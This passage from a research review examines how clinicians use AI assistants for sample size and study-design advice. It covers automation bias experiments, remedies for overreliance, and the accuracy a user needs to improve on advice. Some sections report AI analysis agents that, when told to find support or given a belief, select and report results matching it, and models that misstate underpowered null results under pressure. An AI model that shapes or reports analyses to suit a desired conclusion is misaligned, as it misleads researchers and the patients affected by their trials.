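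Cook and colleagues recommend asking patients and professionals what difference would be important, and also linking the outcome to something people understand better. On a pain scale, for example, planners could compare the scores of patients who say they have improved with those of patients who do not. Patients usually cannot feel their blood pressure fall by 5 mmHg, so planners would need to link it to something else, perhaps strokes. Cook and colleagues advise against simply picking a value larger than the imprecision of the measurement, because a detectable difference may not be important.

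An assistant can help with parts of this work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) suggests that a researcher could describe the expected scale and spread of the measurements and have a language model simulate data that fit or challenge her expectations. For the blood pressure trial, the simulation would show how much the groups overlap. If the difference is 5 mmHg and the standard deviation is 12 mmHg, a random patient on the new drug has a lower reading than a random patient on the standard drug only about 62% of the time. Seeing that overlap could help a clinician recognise that 8 mmHg is optimistic. The paper concerns behavioural research rather than clinical trials, and it proposes the simulation as a first pass for the researcher to refine.

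Simulating data from a known standard deviation is different from asking a model to invent patients and then measuring how much they vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that responses generated by language models vary far less than human ones. It cites research in which a standard power formula, applied to the generated statistics, gave a sample size far too small for a study of people. The same may not hold for invented blood pressure readings, but if the invented patients had a standard deviation of 6 instead of 12, the formula would give 23 per group, and the real trial would have a power of about 29%.

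A clinician who still can't name a target difference can start from a sample size and work out which effects the study could reliably detect. *Sample Size Justification* (2023) includes this method, called a sensitivity power analysis, among its options. If her clinics can recruit 60 patients per group, the trial has 80% power to detect a difference of about 6.1 mmHg. The assistant can do that calculation, and she is well placed to judge whether a new drug is likely to beat the standard one by that much. If she thinks 3 mmHg is more realistic, she learns before recruiting anyone that the trial is too small.

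## Can non-statisticians tell when the advice is wrong?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Searches of PubMed and the web found no experiment that gave clinical researchers deliberately wrong advice on a statistical test or sample size and counted how often they accepted it. In experiments on other tasks, people missed many of an AI system's errors, even when the experimenters had warned them to expect some.

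The most relevant studies involve people checking data analyses they could not have done themselves. Doctors judging a diagnosis are experts in the subject, but experiments on them show more precisely how much wrong advice can worsen people's judgments.

### Business users looking for flaws

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight data analyses by the language model Llama 3.1. None had worked in programming or data science, but all used marketing data in their decisions at least once a month. The analyses covered 27 weeks of sales at a hypothetical TV company. Participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results, which Virk and Liu had checked against the code.

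The participants had good reason to be suspicious. Every analysis contained at least one flaw, and a highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes. They also had to restate the AI's methods in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some serious enough to cause a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. Most did not notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although seasonal sales are basic marketing knowledge. Part of the difficulty was therefore applying what they knew to an unfamiliar kind of analysis.

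Participants found real problems, many of them technical. But some of their objections were mistaken, such as a complaint that more of the data should have been used to test the model than to train it. A clinician could reject a correct sample size for a similarly mistaken reason.

They also noticed explicit mistakes more often than missing steps. This is worrying because the worst errors in study design are often omissions, such as failing to ask about shared nurses.

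Virk and Liu then gave 18 other professionals new analyses, divided into clear steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps caught the pricing error, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternatives for each step, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to show which layout is better.

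Because every analysis was flawed, the study also can't show how often participants would have objected to a sound one. Clinicians who do research usually know more statistics than marketing staff. But few users of an AI assistant get a warning, a bonus and an instruction to look for mistakes, so everyday checking is probably less thorough.

### Biologists who can look at the cells

Researchers check an AI analysis more easily when they have something to compare it with. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists, who study how cells are arranged in tissue, working on their own data with Claude Science, an Anthropic product that writes and runs analysis code. One common step is to mark the boundary of every cell in an image. A biologist can check this step by laying the boundaries over the original image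 and seeing whether they follow the cells.

All ten participants inspected images to judge the AI's work. Four opened their data or results in napari, a separate image viewer, and one of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Eight had trouble following what the AI was doing while it ran.

The study by Hugie and colleagues shows how much biologists' checking depended on the tissue image and on years of looking at such images. It does not measure how often they missed errors, because the researchers did not plant any. A clinician who receives a sample size has no such image to check it against. She can compare it with the sizes of similar published trials, but those may have been too small.

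### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors often follow wrong advice even when they have the evidence and training to judge it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

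| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Their ratings had no consequences, and the suggestions were wrong 12 times in 40, far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced readers, but not how often it would do so at work.

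The experience that helped was experience with the task itself. Similarly, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training markedly protected against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A cardiology professor with decades of patient experience may still be closer to the inexperienced radiologists when she judges a power calculation.

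An AI system can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez reports a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cases where the AI had failed to flag a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers could see the whole image, but apparently took the missing flag as a sign that there was no cancer. Similarly, a clinician might assume that her nurses don't affect the sample size because the assistant didn't ask about them.

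*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

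The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss among those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been larger. The course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. If clinicians treat statistical advice the same way, they would also follow a statistician's mistakes, and the risk would depend more on how often the adviser is wrong than on whether the adviser is a person.

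### What carries over to statistics

The exact size of these effects does not carry over to study design, because the experiments used error rates of 30% or more and gave participants minutes to decide. A clinician planning a trial has more at stake, and can take a week, ask a colleague and show the plan to a funder or an ethics committee.

The tendency to follow wrong advice probably carries over to study design, and it could be stronger there. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. Both conditions apply when an AI assistant gives a non-statistician a sample size. People with less expertise may also benefit most from correct advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models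 in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Non-statisticians are also less able to work out an answer of their own, and without one they have nothing to compare the advice with. The radiologists could form their own opinion of a mammogram, but the non-statisticians who worked without AI in the PowerGPT trial got only about a third of sample sizes right.

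Clinicians can still catch some errors in statistical advice more easily than others. The table compares how easy the mistakes from earlier examples are to catch.

| Error in the advice | What the clinician sees | What she must know to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A target difference of 8 mmHg | A stated assumption | How well such drugs usually work |
| No allowance for dropout | "Enrol 91 per group" | That 91 patients must still be there at the end |
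| Shared nurses overlooked | An ordinary t-test | That patients of the same nurse tend to have similar results |
| A term missing from the survival formula | A full calculation that ends in 84 patients | The correct formula |

She is well placed to catch the first if the assistant states the assumption and she thinks to question it. Catching the others requires statistical knowledge, although a little would be enough for dropout.

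### Why wrong advice can look right

People who cannot check an answer tend to judge it by other signs, such as fluent writing, a confident tone, a worked formula or a reference. These signs are useful only if they appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

Fluency and confidence are poor guides to whether an answer is right, because a language model writes right and wrong answers in much the same style. A worked formula isn't much better. For the blood pressure trial, the calculations that give 91 and 36 patients per group look identical except for the target difference. Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead, as it did when Dobler and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plan a survival trial.

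References can be more informative, which makes them dangerous when they mislead. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

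When most of the doctors who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise, so apparent support was a useful sign that the answer was right. But when CORA was wrong and a doctor's own first answer was right, the doctor resisted CORA in 23 of 25 cases after seeing no supporting source, and in only 8 of 23 after thinking they saw one.

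These numbers are small, and the doctors' ratings may partly reflect what they already believed, since people may read sources more generously when they find an answer convincing. The result is still relevant to sample size calculations. An assistant might cite a real trial for a standard deviation of 12 mmHg even though that trial enrolled much more uniform patients than the planned study will. The sample would then be too small, even though the trial did report that figure.

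An explanation written by a language model can be worse than no explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. On average, 30% of these were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

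| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (approximate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (approximate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The two approximate rows are calculated from the reported acceptance and accuracy rates and the 30% share of wrong answers. People with the AI explanation missed more than twice as many errors as those with the full article, but felt just as sure of their judgements. A clinician's feeling that she has checked an answer properly may therefore be a poor guide to whether she has. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because those with the explanation also rejected fewer right answers.

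The most useful sign would be a warning from the assistant when it has no basis for its answer. Assistants don't give such warnings reliably, as ChatGPT's default effect size of 0.5 shows, so users can be misled if they take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

### Warnings, explanations and other remedies

Several changes to how an assistant presents its advice reduce overreliance, but they often make people reject more good advice too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three such changes on 400 people recruited online. Participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad.

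One group saw ordinary advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify the information. A third saw advice with highlights on words that the model had been uncertain about. The last group got an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice ignored |
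|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers both significantly reduced overreliance. The increases in ignored good advice could be due to chance on these questions, but there was a clear increase in the bean task. That task is also more like choosing a sample size, because the advice is a number. When Bo and colleagues counted any move towards the advice as reliance, withholding the final figure cut overreliance from 85% to 57% but raised underreliance from 9% to 33%.

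Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree 100 times and the assistant is right in 85 of these cases. If highlighting had the same effect as on the logic questions, the user would reject about 12 more right answers and about 3 more wrong ones. If the advice were right only half the time, the user would gain slightly. A remedy that looks good in an experiment with many planted errors could therefore do harm when the assistant is usually right.

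The simple reminder did best on the logic questions, where it significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, but it made no clear difference to the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore a message they see every day. The business users in Virk and Liu's study had a more explicit warning on every task and still missed serious flaws. A warning can make people more suspicious, but a clinician would still need to know that patients who share a nurse require a different calculation.

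Participants' confidence was again a poor guide to whether they had been right to follow or ignore the advice. On the logic questions, it rose more after they made the wrong choice than after they made the right one.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. This could help a clinician without statistical training, because she can still see whether the numbers in an explanation agree. But if the assistant used a target difference of 8 mmHg throughout, she would see no inconsistency, even if that figure were wrong.

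Another remedy is to have users answer before they see the advice. All participants in the studies by Bo and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues did this, and many still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so answering first may still have helped somewhat. It can also backfire. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their own initial errors. Similarly, a clinician who hopes that 40 patients per group will be enough may be too quick to accept an AI's answer of 36.

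Many clinicians can't calculate a sample size before asking an AI assistant, but they could write down what they do know, such as the smallest worthwhile fall in blood pressure, how many patients usually drop out and which clinicians will treat which patients. They could then compare these notes with the assistant's assumptions, although no study seems to have tested this approach for sample sizes.

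An assistant could also respond to how much the user trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 questions with AI advice, learn the right answer after each one, and rate their trust from 0 to 10. Some participants were doctors making diagnoses. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

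The researchers then adapted the advice. When trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when it rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a test with a small language model and school science questions, this reduced both kinds of error:

- At low trust, the share of right answers that people rejected fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.
- At high trust, the share of wrong answers that they accepted fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.
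- Across both situations, final accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

These figures cover only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. A forced ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced mistakes among very trusting users. Telling users with low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

This approach avoids much of the usual trade-off because it encourages doubt in some users and acceptance in others. A reason against the advice could also cover an omission, for example that the sample would be too small if patients shared a nurse. But the method requires an estimate of how far the user trusts the assistant, and Srinivasan and Thomason's attempts to infer this from people's behaviour worked poorly. Their participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a clinician planning a trial rarely does.

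### How good a checker has to be

Checking improves a user's decisions only if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. If p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right answers she accepts and c is the share of wrong answers she corrects, then:

**Final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c**

Suppose the advice is right 85% of the time. A user who accepts 95% of the right answers and corrects 20% of the wrong ones ends up with the right answer 83.75% of the time (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20), slightly less than the 85% she would get by accepting everything. If she accepts 98% of the right answers and corrects half of the wrong ones, she reaches 90.8%.

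| User | Advice 60% right | Advice 85% right | Advice 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Accepts 95% of right answers, corrects 20% of wrong ones | 65.0% | 83.75% | 91.25% |
| Accepts 98% of right answers, corrects 50% of wrong ones | 78.8% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The more accurate the advice, the harder it is to improve on. When the advice is right 85% of the time, a user who rejects 5% of the right answers must correct at least 28% of the wrong ones to do as well as accepting every answer. When it is right 95% of the time, she must correct 95% of the wrong ones, because wrong answers are so rare that rejecting a few right ones cancels out the benefit.

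The formula assumes that every right answer the user rejects ends up wrong. If the first user instead found a correct replacement 32% of the time, the rate for unaided non-statisticians in the PowerGPT trial, she would reach 85.1% with advice that is 85% right, so all her checking would gain her almost nothing.

The formula also gives all errors equal weight. Changing a correct sample size of 91 patients per group to 100 wastes some money, while accepting an incorrect 36 could ruin the trial. A user who catches mainly the large errors may therefore improve her studies even if her overall accuracy falls slightly.

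Even specialists can do worse by judging an assistant's answers than by accepting them all. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. With its help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which is still lower than if they had copied every answer. They kept 31 right answers when CORA was wrong, but did not adopt 61 right answers from CORA when their own were wrong. CORA was very accurate on these benchmark questions, so the result doesn't justify copying its diagnoses in a clinic.

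*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests a similar problem. Clinicians first disagreed with the AI on 499 images. They then accepted its diagnosis for 395 of them and were right in 95.9% of those cases. They rejected it for the other 104 and were right in only 31.7%. If the AI was right in at least 34 of those 104 cases, the clinicians would have made more correct diagnoses by accepting its diagnosis every time.

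A clinician's accuracy depends a lot on what she does when she doubts an answer. Suppose the first user in the table, instead of replacing doubtful answers herself, refers them to a statistician who always gets them right. Out of 100 answers that are 85% right, she would refer about seven, of which three would be wrong. Her accuracy would rise to 88%, because doubting a right answer would now only take up the statistician's time. The second user would refer about nine and reach 92.5%.

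A clinician with no statistician to ask needs much more skill than one who has one. She has to recognise wrong answers without rejecting many right ones and notice when the assistant has left something out, and the ten business users struggled with both. She then has to find the correct answer herself, which few non-statisticians could do for a survival trial or a trial that randomises clinics.

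## How does poor advice lead to inconsistent designs and reporting errors?

Wrong advice does harm only once a clinician builds a study on it. Other people usually see the plan before recruitment starts, so whether a mistake reaches publication depends on them as well as on the clinician.

A web search found no correction, rejection or retraction attributed to AI advice on study design. The nearest match, reported in Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, was the retraction of a paper about ChatGPT, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT had designed the study. The link between bad advice and flawed papers is therefore an inference from evidence about the separate steps. Cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because readers cannot tell where a sample size came from unless the authors disclose it.

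### From an accepted answer to a published paper

Suppose the clinician planning the blood pressure trial accepts an assistant's answer of 36 patients per group, which assumes that the new drug will lower blood pressure by 8 mmHg more than the standard one. She puts the number in her grant application and protocol, then in a public registry and later in the paper.

| Step | Who could notice | What they usually see | What the team can still change |
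|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application | The funder's reviewers | A summary of the design and sample size | Everything |
| Protocol | The ethics committee | The calculation and the planned analysis | Everything |
| Registration | Anyone who looks it up | The primary outcome and number of patients | Everything, if recruitment has not begun |
| Paper | Journal reviewers | The results and a short account of the calculation | The analysis and the wording |

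The clinician's error is an unjustified assumption, and the ethics committee is well placed to catch it because it sees the full protocol before the first patient joins. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers, 2025) examined 50 trials that a Dutch committee approved between 2015 and 2018. The committee commented on the sample size in nine trials and raised possible calculation errors in five, but only three of its comments asked the investigators to justify their assumptions.

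Her target of 8 mmHg might not have stood out either. In 23 of the 50 final protocols, the investigators gave no reason for their target difference. In 40 trials, the target was larger than the observed effect, with a median target of 0.60 standard deviations and a median result of 0.43. Not all of those targets were mistakes, because a team can reasonably aim to detect the smallest difference that matters and then find a smaller effect. But the committee's review brought the target closer to the eventual result in only one trial, by correcting a calculation error.

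Even a useful comment can lead to new mistakes. One team changed its sample size three times during the review, by +30%, −42% and +14%, each time to correct an error.

These figures come from one committee and cover only simple two-group trials that it had approved. Jansen and colleagues left out trials that randomise clinics, which need harder calculations.

Funders may see the design even earlier, but 24 of the 50 trials had no funder apart from the sponsor. Evidence on how often funders catch errors is hard to find. In *Reporting and communication of sample size calculations in adaptive clinical trials*, Zhang, Dimairo and colleagues (2024) reviewed grant applications as well as protocols, but they studied how investigators report sample sizes, not how often funders catch errors.

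A registration is less useful for checking a trial's design. Tang and colleagues note that records on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, leave out much of the information relevant to the choice of design. The record for the blood pressure trial would probably list 72 patients without explaining that number.

Journal reviewers can recalculate the sample size if the paper gives the inputs. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main guideline for reporting trials, recommends that authors give enough detail for others to replicate the calculation, including the source of each quantity. Only 18 of the 44 papers that Jansen and colleagues checked had a complete calculation. A reviewer who finds that a trial was too small can make the authors say so, but by then it is too late to add patients.

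### A sample size for one test and an analysis with another

A study can also go wrong even when each piece of advice is sound by itself. A clinician may ask for a sample size while planning, then ask in a new chat two years later how to analyse the data, and the recommended analysis may not fit the sample size calculation.

In the blood pressure trial, the sample size of 91 patients per group was based on a t-test on the six-month reading. Suppose the nurses also recorded each patient's blood pressure every month. Given six readings per patient, an assistant may well recommend a repeated-measures model, and a simple version of that model compares the two groups' average pressure over the six months. If any two readings from the same patient have a correlation of 0.6, the average of a patient's six readings has a standard deviation of 12 × √((1 + 5 × 0.6)/6), or 9.8 mmHg, compared with 12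 mmHg for a single reading.

| Analysis of the same 91 patients per group | Power if the drug works fully from the first month | Power if its effect builds up evenly to 5 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on the final reading | 80% | 80% |
| Average of six monthly readings | 93% | 52% |

If the drug works immediately, the new analysis is more powerful and 61 patients per group would have been enough. If the effect builds up gradually, the average difference over the six months is only 2.9 mmHg, so the trial is too small. The analysis also no longer matches the question in the protocol.

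The clinician could make a worse error by running an ordinary t-test on all 546 readings per group as if they came from 546 people. The calculated standard error would be half its true size, and the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 33%.

Mismatches like these are common in at least one field. *Sample size calculation practices in original research articles* (Sánchez-Tito, 2026) reviewed 631 papers that a dental journal published between 2021 and 2025. Only 176 reported a sample size calculation, and only nine of those calculations were both complete and consistent with the analysis. Many authors had planned for a simple comparison of two groups and then used repeated measurements or several factors at once.

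The count of nine treats missing details the same as real mismatches, so it does not mean that the other 167 papers used the wrong sample size. It may be slightly too high, because the review's table gives no effect size for one of the nine. Two-thirds of the 631 papers were laboratory studies, and the clinical ones did better. Designs with repeated measurements do not always need larger samples, as the blood pressure example shows, so Sánchez-Tito's claim that they do is too broad.

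*Generating occlusion clinical cases with large language models* (Abozaed, Alshenaiber and colleagues, November 2026) has a more serious problem of the same kind. The study compared the quality of teaching cases that three AI models wrote for dental students. Its power calculation assumed a medium effect and required about 159 independent cases, so each model wrote 54. But each model wrote all of its cases in one session, and cases from one session may resemble each other. If their intracluster correlation were 0.05, the usual correction would reduce each model's 54 cases to the equivalent of about 15 independent ones.

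Abozaed and colleagues ran only one session per model, so the results cannot show whether Claude scored higher because it is better at the task or because that session happened to go well. More cases from the same sessions would not have solved this. The team also switched from the planned analysis of variance to a rank-based test because the scores were skewed, but this matters much less. They acknowledge that their calculation, which they attribute to the program G*Power, ignored possible dependence. There is no evidence that AI advice caused the problem.

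### How common were these errors before AI assistants?

Researchers often made such mistakes without AI. *Reporting of statistical sample size calculations in publications of trials*, a review of eye trials, recalculated 24 sample sizes, and only 10 of its results were within two people per group of the published number. A two-person margin is strict, especially for large trials. The review also cites a 2009 study by Charles and colleagues, who found a discrepancy of more than 10% in 47 of the 157 articles they could check.

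The same review reported better results for trials published in December 2014. Among the 40% that gave enough information for a recalculation, the median discrepancy was zero, and half of the recalculated sample sizes fell between 4.6% below and 3% above the published ones. The main problem was that the other 60% didn't give enough information to check.

Blood pressure research has had both inconsistent designs and reporting errors. *Estimating the sample size of sham-controlled randomized controlled trials using existing evidence* examined six trials of renal denervation, a procedure that treats high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys. It reproduced the sample size calculation for three trials but not for a fourth, and the other two had no calculation.

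Discrepancies between planned and reported analyses also have a long history. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* found three studies that compared the analysis methods in different documents from the same trial. The methods differed in 3 of 42 trials in one study and in 7 of 8 in another, but these samples are too small to give a reliable overall rate. Ordak cites a survey of COVID-19 papers in which only 39% met the requirements of statistical validity, which is a rough guide to how often tests are misused.

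A bad calculation in a new paper is no evidence that its authors used an assistant. To show that assistants have increased errors, researchers would have to compare error rates in studies planned with and without them. Sánchez-Tito found no significant link between publication year and consistency from 2021 to 2025, when ChatGPT became widely available. But the review did not record who had used AI, so the overall result could mask an effect among those who had.

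### Different designs for similar questions

Two clinicians with nearly the same question can get different designs because they use different assistants or word the question differently. The answer may also change from one chat to the next, as some of ChatGPT's sample sizes did.

The cancer trial benchmark by Tang and colleagues shows how much the choice of model can matter. Given the same basic description of each trial, Llama 4 Maverick recommended the expected class of design for 75% of the 617 trials and Claude Opus 5 for 25%, so the two must have disagreed on at least half of them. Always naming the most common class would have scored nearly as well as Llama, so its higher score does not show better judgement. The gap between models narrowed when the researchers added protocol details and design factors, with all five models scoring between 72% and 91%.

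The wording of the prompt also affects the quality of the advice. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested models on 46 protocols for studies of drug use and safety. Their answers on study design were generally more relevant and better justified with one prompting strategy than with another. In *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models*, models failed to check a test's assumptions when given a bare request and produced better results with more structured prompts.

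Studies with different designs are harder to combine, even if each design is valid. If one trial reports average blood pressure at six months and another reports how many patients got below 140 mmHg, a later review cannot simply pool the two results.

### Many agents and one dataset

Several experiments from 2026 show how much such choices can change a result. They use AI agents, assistants that write and run their own code to carry out a whole analysis.

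Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three datasets, including one from a randomised trial of AI coding tools. They fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate but varied the AI model and the instructions. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed an audit by another AI model. Agents strongly encouraged to find support for the hypothesis declared it supported more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, without encouraging a search for support, made much less difference.

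A stated belief had a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). The researchers gave 160 agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results at first, but their results then diverged, and their choices of which model to report widened the gap. On a question about immigration and support for welfare, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views.

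Most of these analyses looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160. Three human experts rated each analysis in a sample of 40, and 31 of the analyses passed with a majority. The experts often disagreed with each other, so a pass is only moderately reassuring. But a journal reviewer would also have difficulty judging an analysis, because the paper shows only the chosen one and not the 99 others. Each agent's work took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

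Like p-hacking, this kind of selection affects the analysis of finished data rather than the design of a new trial. Disagreements between agents about what to measure are more relevant to design. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents analysed ten years of stock market data. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Trial planners make a similar choice when they pick a primary outcome.

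### When everyone gets the same advice

If assistants all gave the same answer, studies would be more consistent but might share the same mistake. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make research more uniform. It ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question and compared them with teams of human researchers.

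Codex used about as many different statistical models as the human teams, and Claude Code used nearly three times as many, so the agents were not more uniform overall. Their estimates were broadly close to the human ones. Telling the agents to hold an anti-immigration view did not shift their average estimates, although beliefs did matter in the experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou. One possible reason is that the agents in that experiment had to pick a single result from 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything their agents ran.

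However, agents that vary a lot overall can still agree on one important decision. Half of Claude Code's runs included an analysis of the same 13 countries as an earlier study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams used a multilevel model that groups the data by country and year, which is one way to handle clustering. One Claude Code run and no Codex run used such a model, though Claude Code's plans often named other ways to handle clustering.

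In Gao and Xiao's study, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions. The agents may have done this partly because they were told to give an average change per year.

Agreement between agents can also come from copying. When the researchers showed the agents five highly rated reports, 71% of the agents that had used one particular measure of market efficiency switched to the one in the reports. Written reviews from other AI agents had barely reduced the disagreement. If the reports had contained a mistake, many agents would probably have copied it too.

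Mistakes are more dangerous when several studies share them, because the resulting errors can look like independent confirmation. For example, ten trials might test coaching programmes that make no difference, with each nurse treating patients in only one arm. An analysis that ignores which nurse treated each patient might give a false positive 20% of the time, roughly the rate in the worst simulations by Kahan and Morris.

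| Teams that overlook the nurses | Chance that at least two of the ten trials find a false difference |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| One | 13% |
| All ten | 62% |

A reviewer comparing the trials might notice if one careless team's method differed from the rest, but if ten teams used the same flawed method, none would stand out and their false positives would seem to support each other.

Users may not know that the assistant made a choice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) discusses Messeri and Crockett's argument that widely used AI tools can build in decisions, such as how to turn a research question into something measurable, which users then adopt without noticing. In study design, the default effect size of 0.5 is an example. If an assistant routinely supplied it, many trials of unrelated treatments would be the same size.

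Uniform advice also has an advantage. If a popular assistant started asking every user "Who will treat which patients?", thousands of clinicians would see a question that many would never have thought of. Correcting a common error in one product could help far more people than correcting one textbook. But someone has to discover the error first, and researchers have little reason to look for it when all the trials share it.

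### Wording that changes the conclusion

An assistant can add a second error when it explains the results. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model summaries of invented results and asked it what they showed. They collected 30 responses for each combination of four kinds of result and four wordings, or 480 in all. A second model compared every response with the correct interpretation.

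The table gives the share of responses that got the conclusion wrong. A null result is a finding of no significant difference, and it is underpowered if the study was too small to show whether there is an effect.

| Results in the summary | Neutral wording | Request for honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to find significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
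| Apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null from a large enough study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Underpowered null | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Most of the responses counted in the 100% correctly avoided claiming an effect and mentioned the small sample, but they wrongly described the result as a clean or credible null. The study could not distinguish between no effect and one it had missed.

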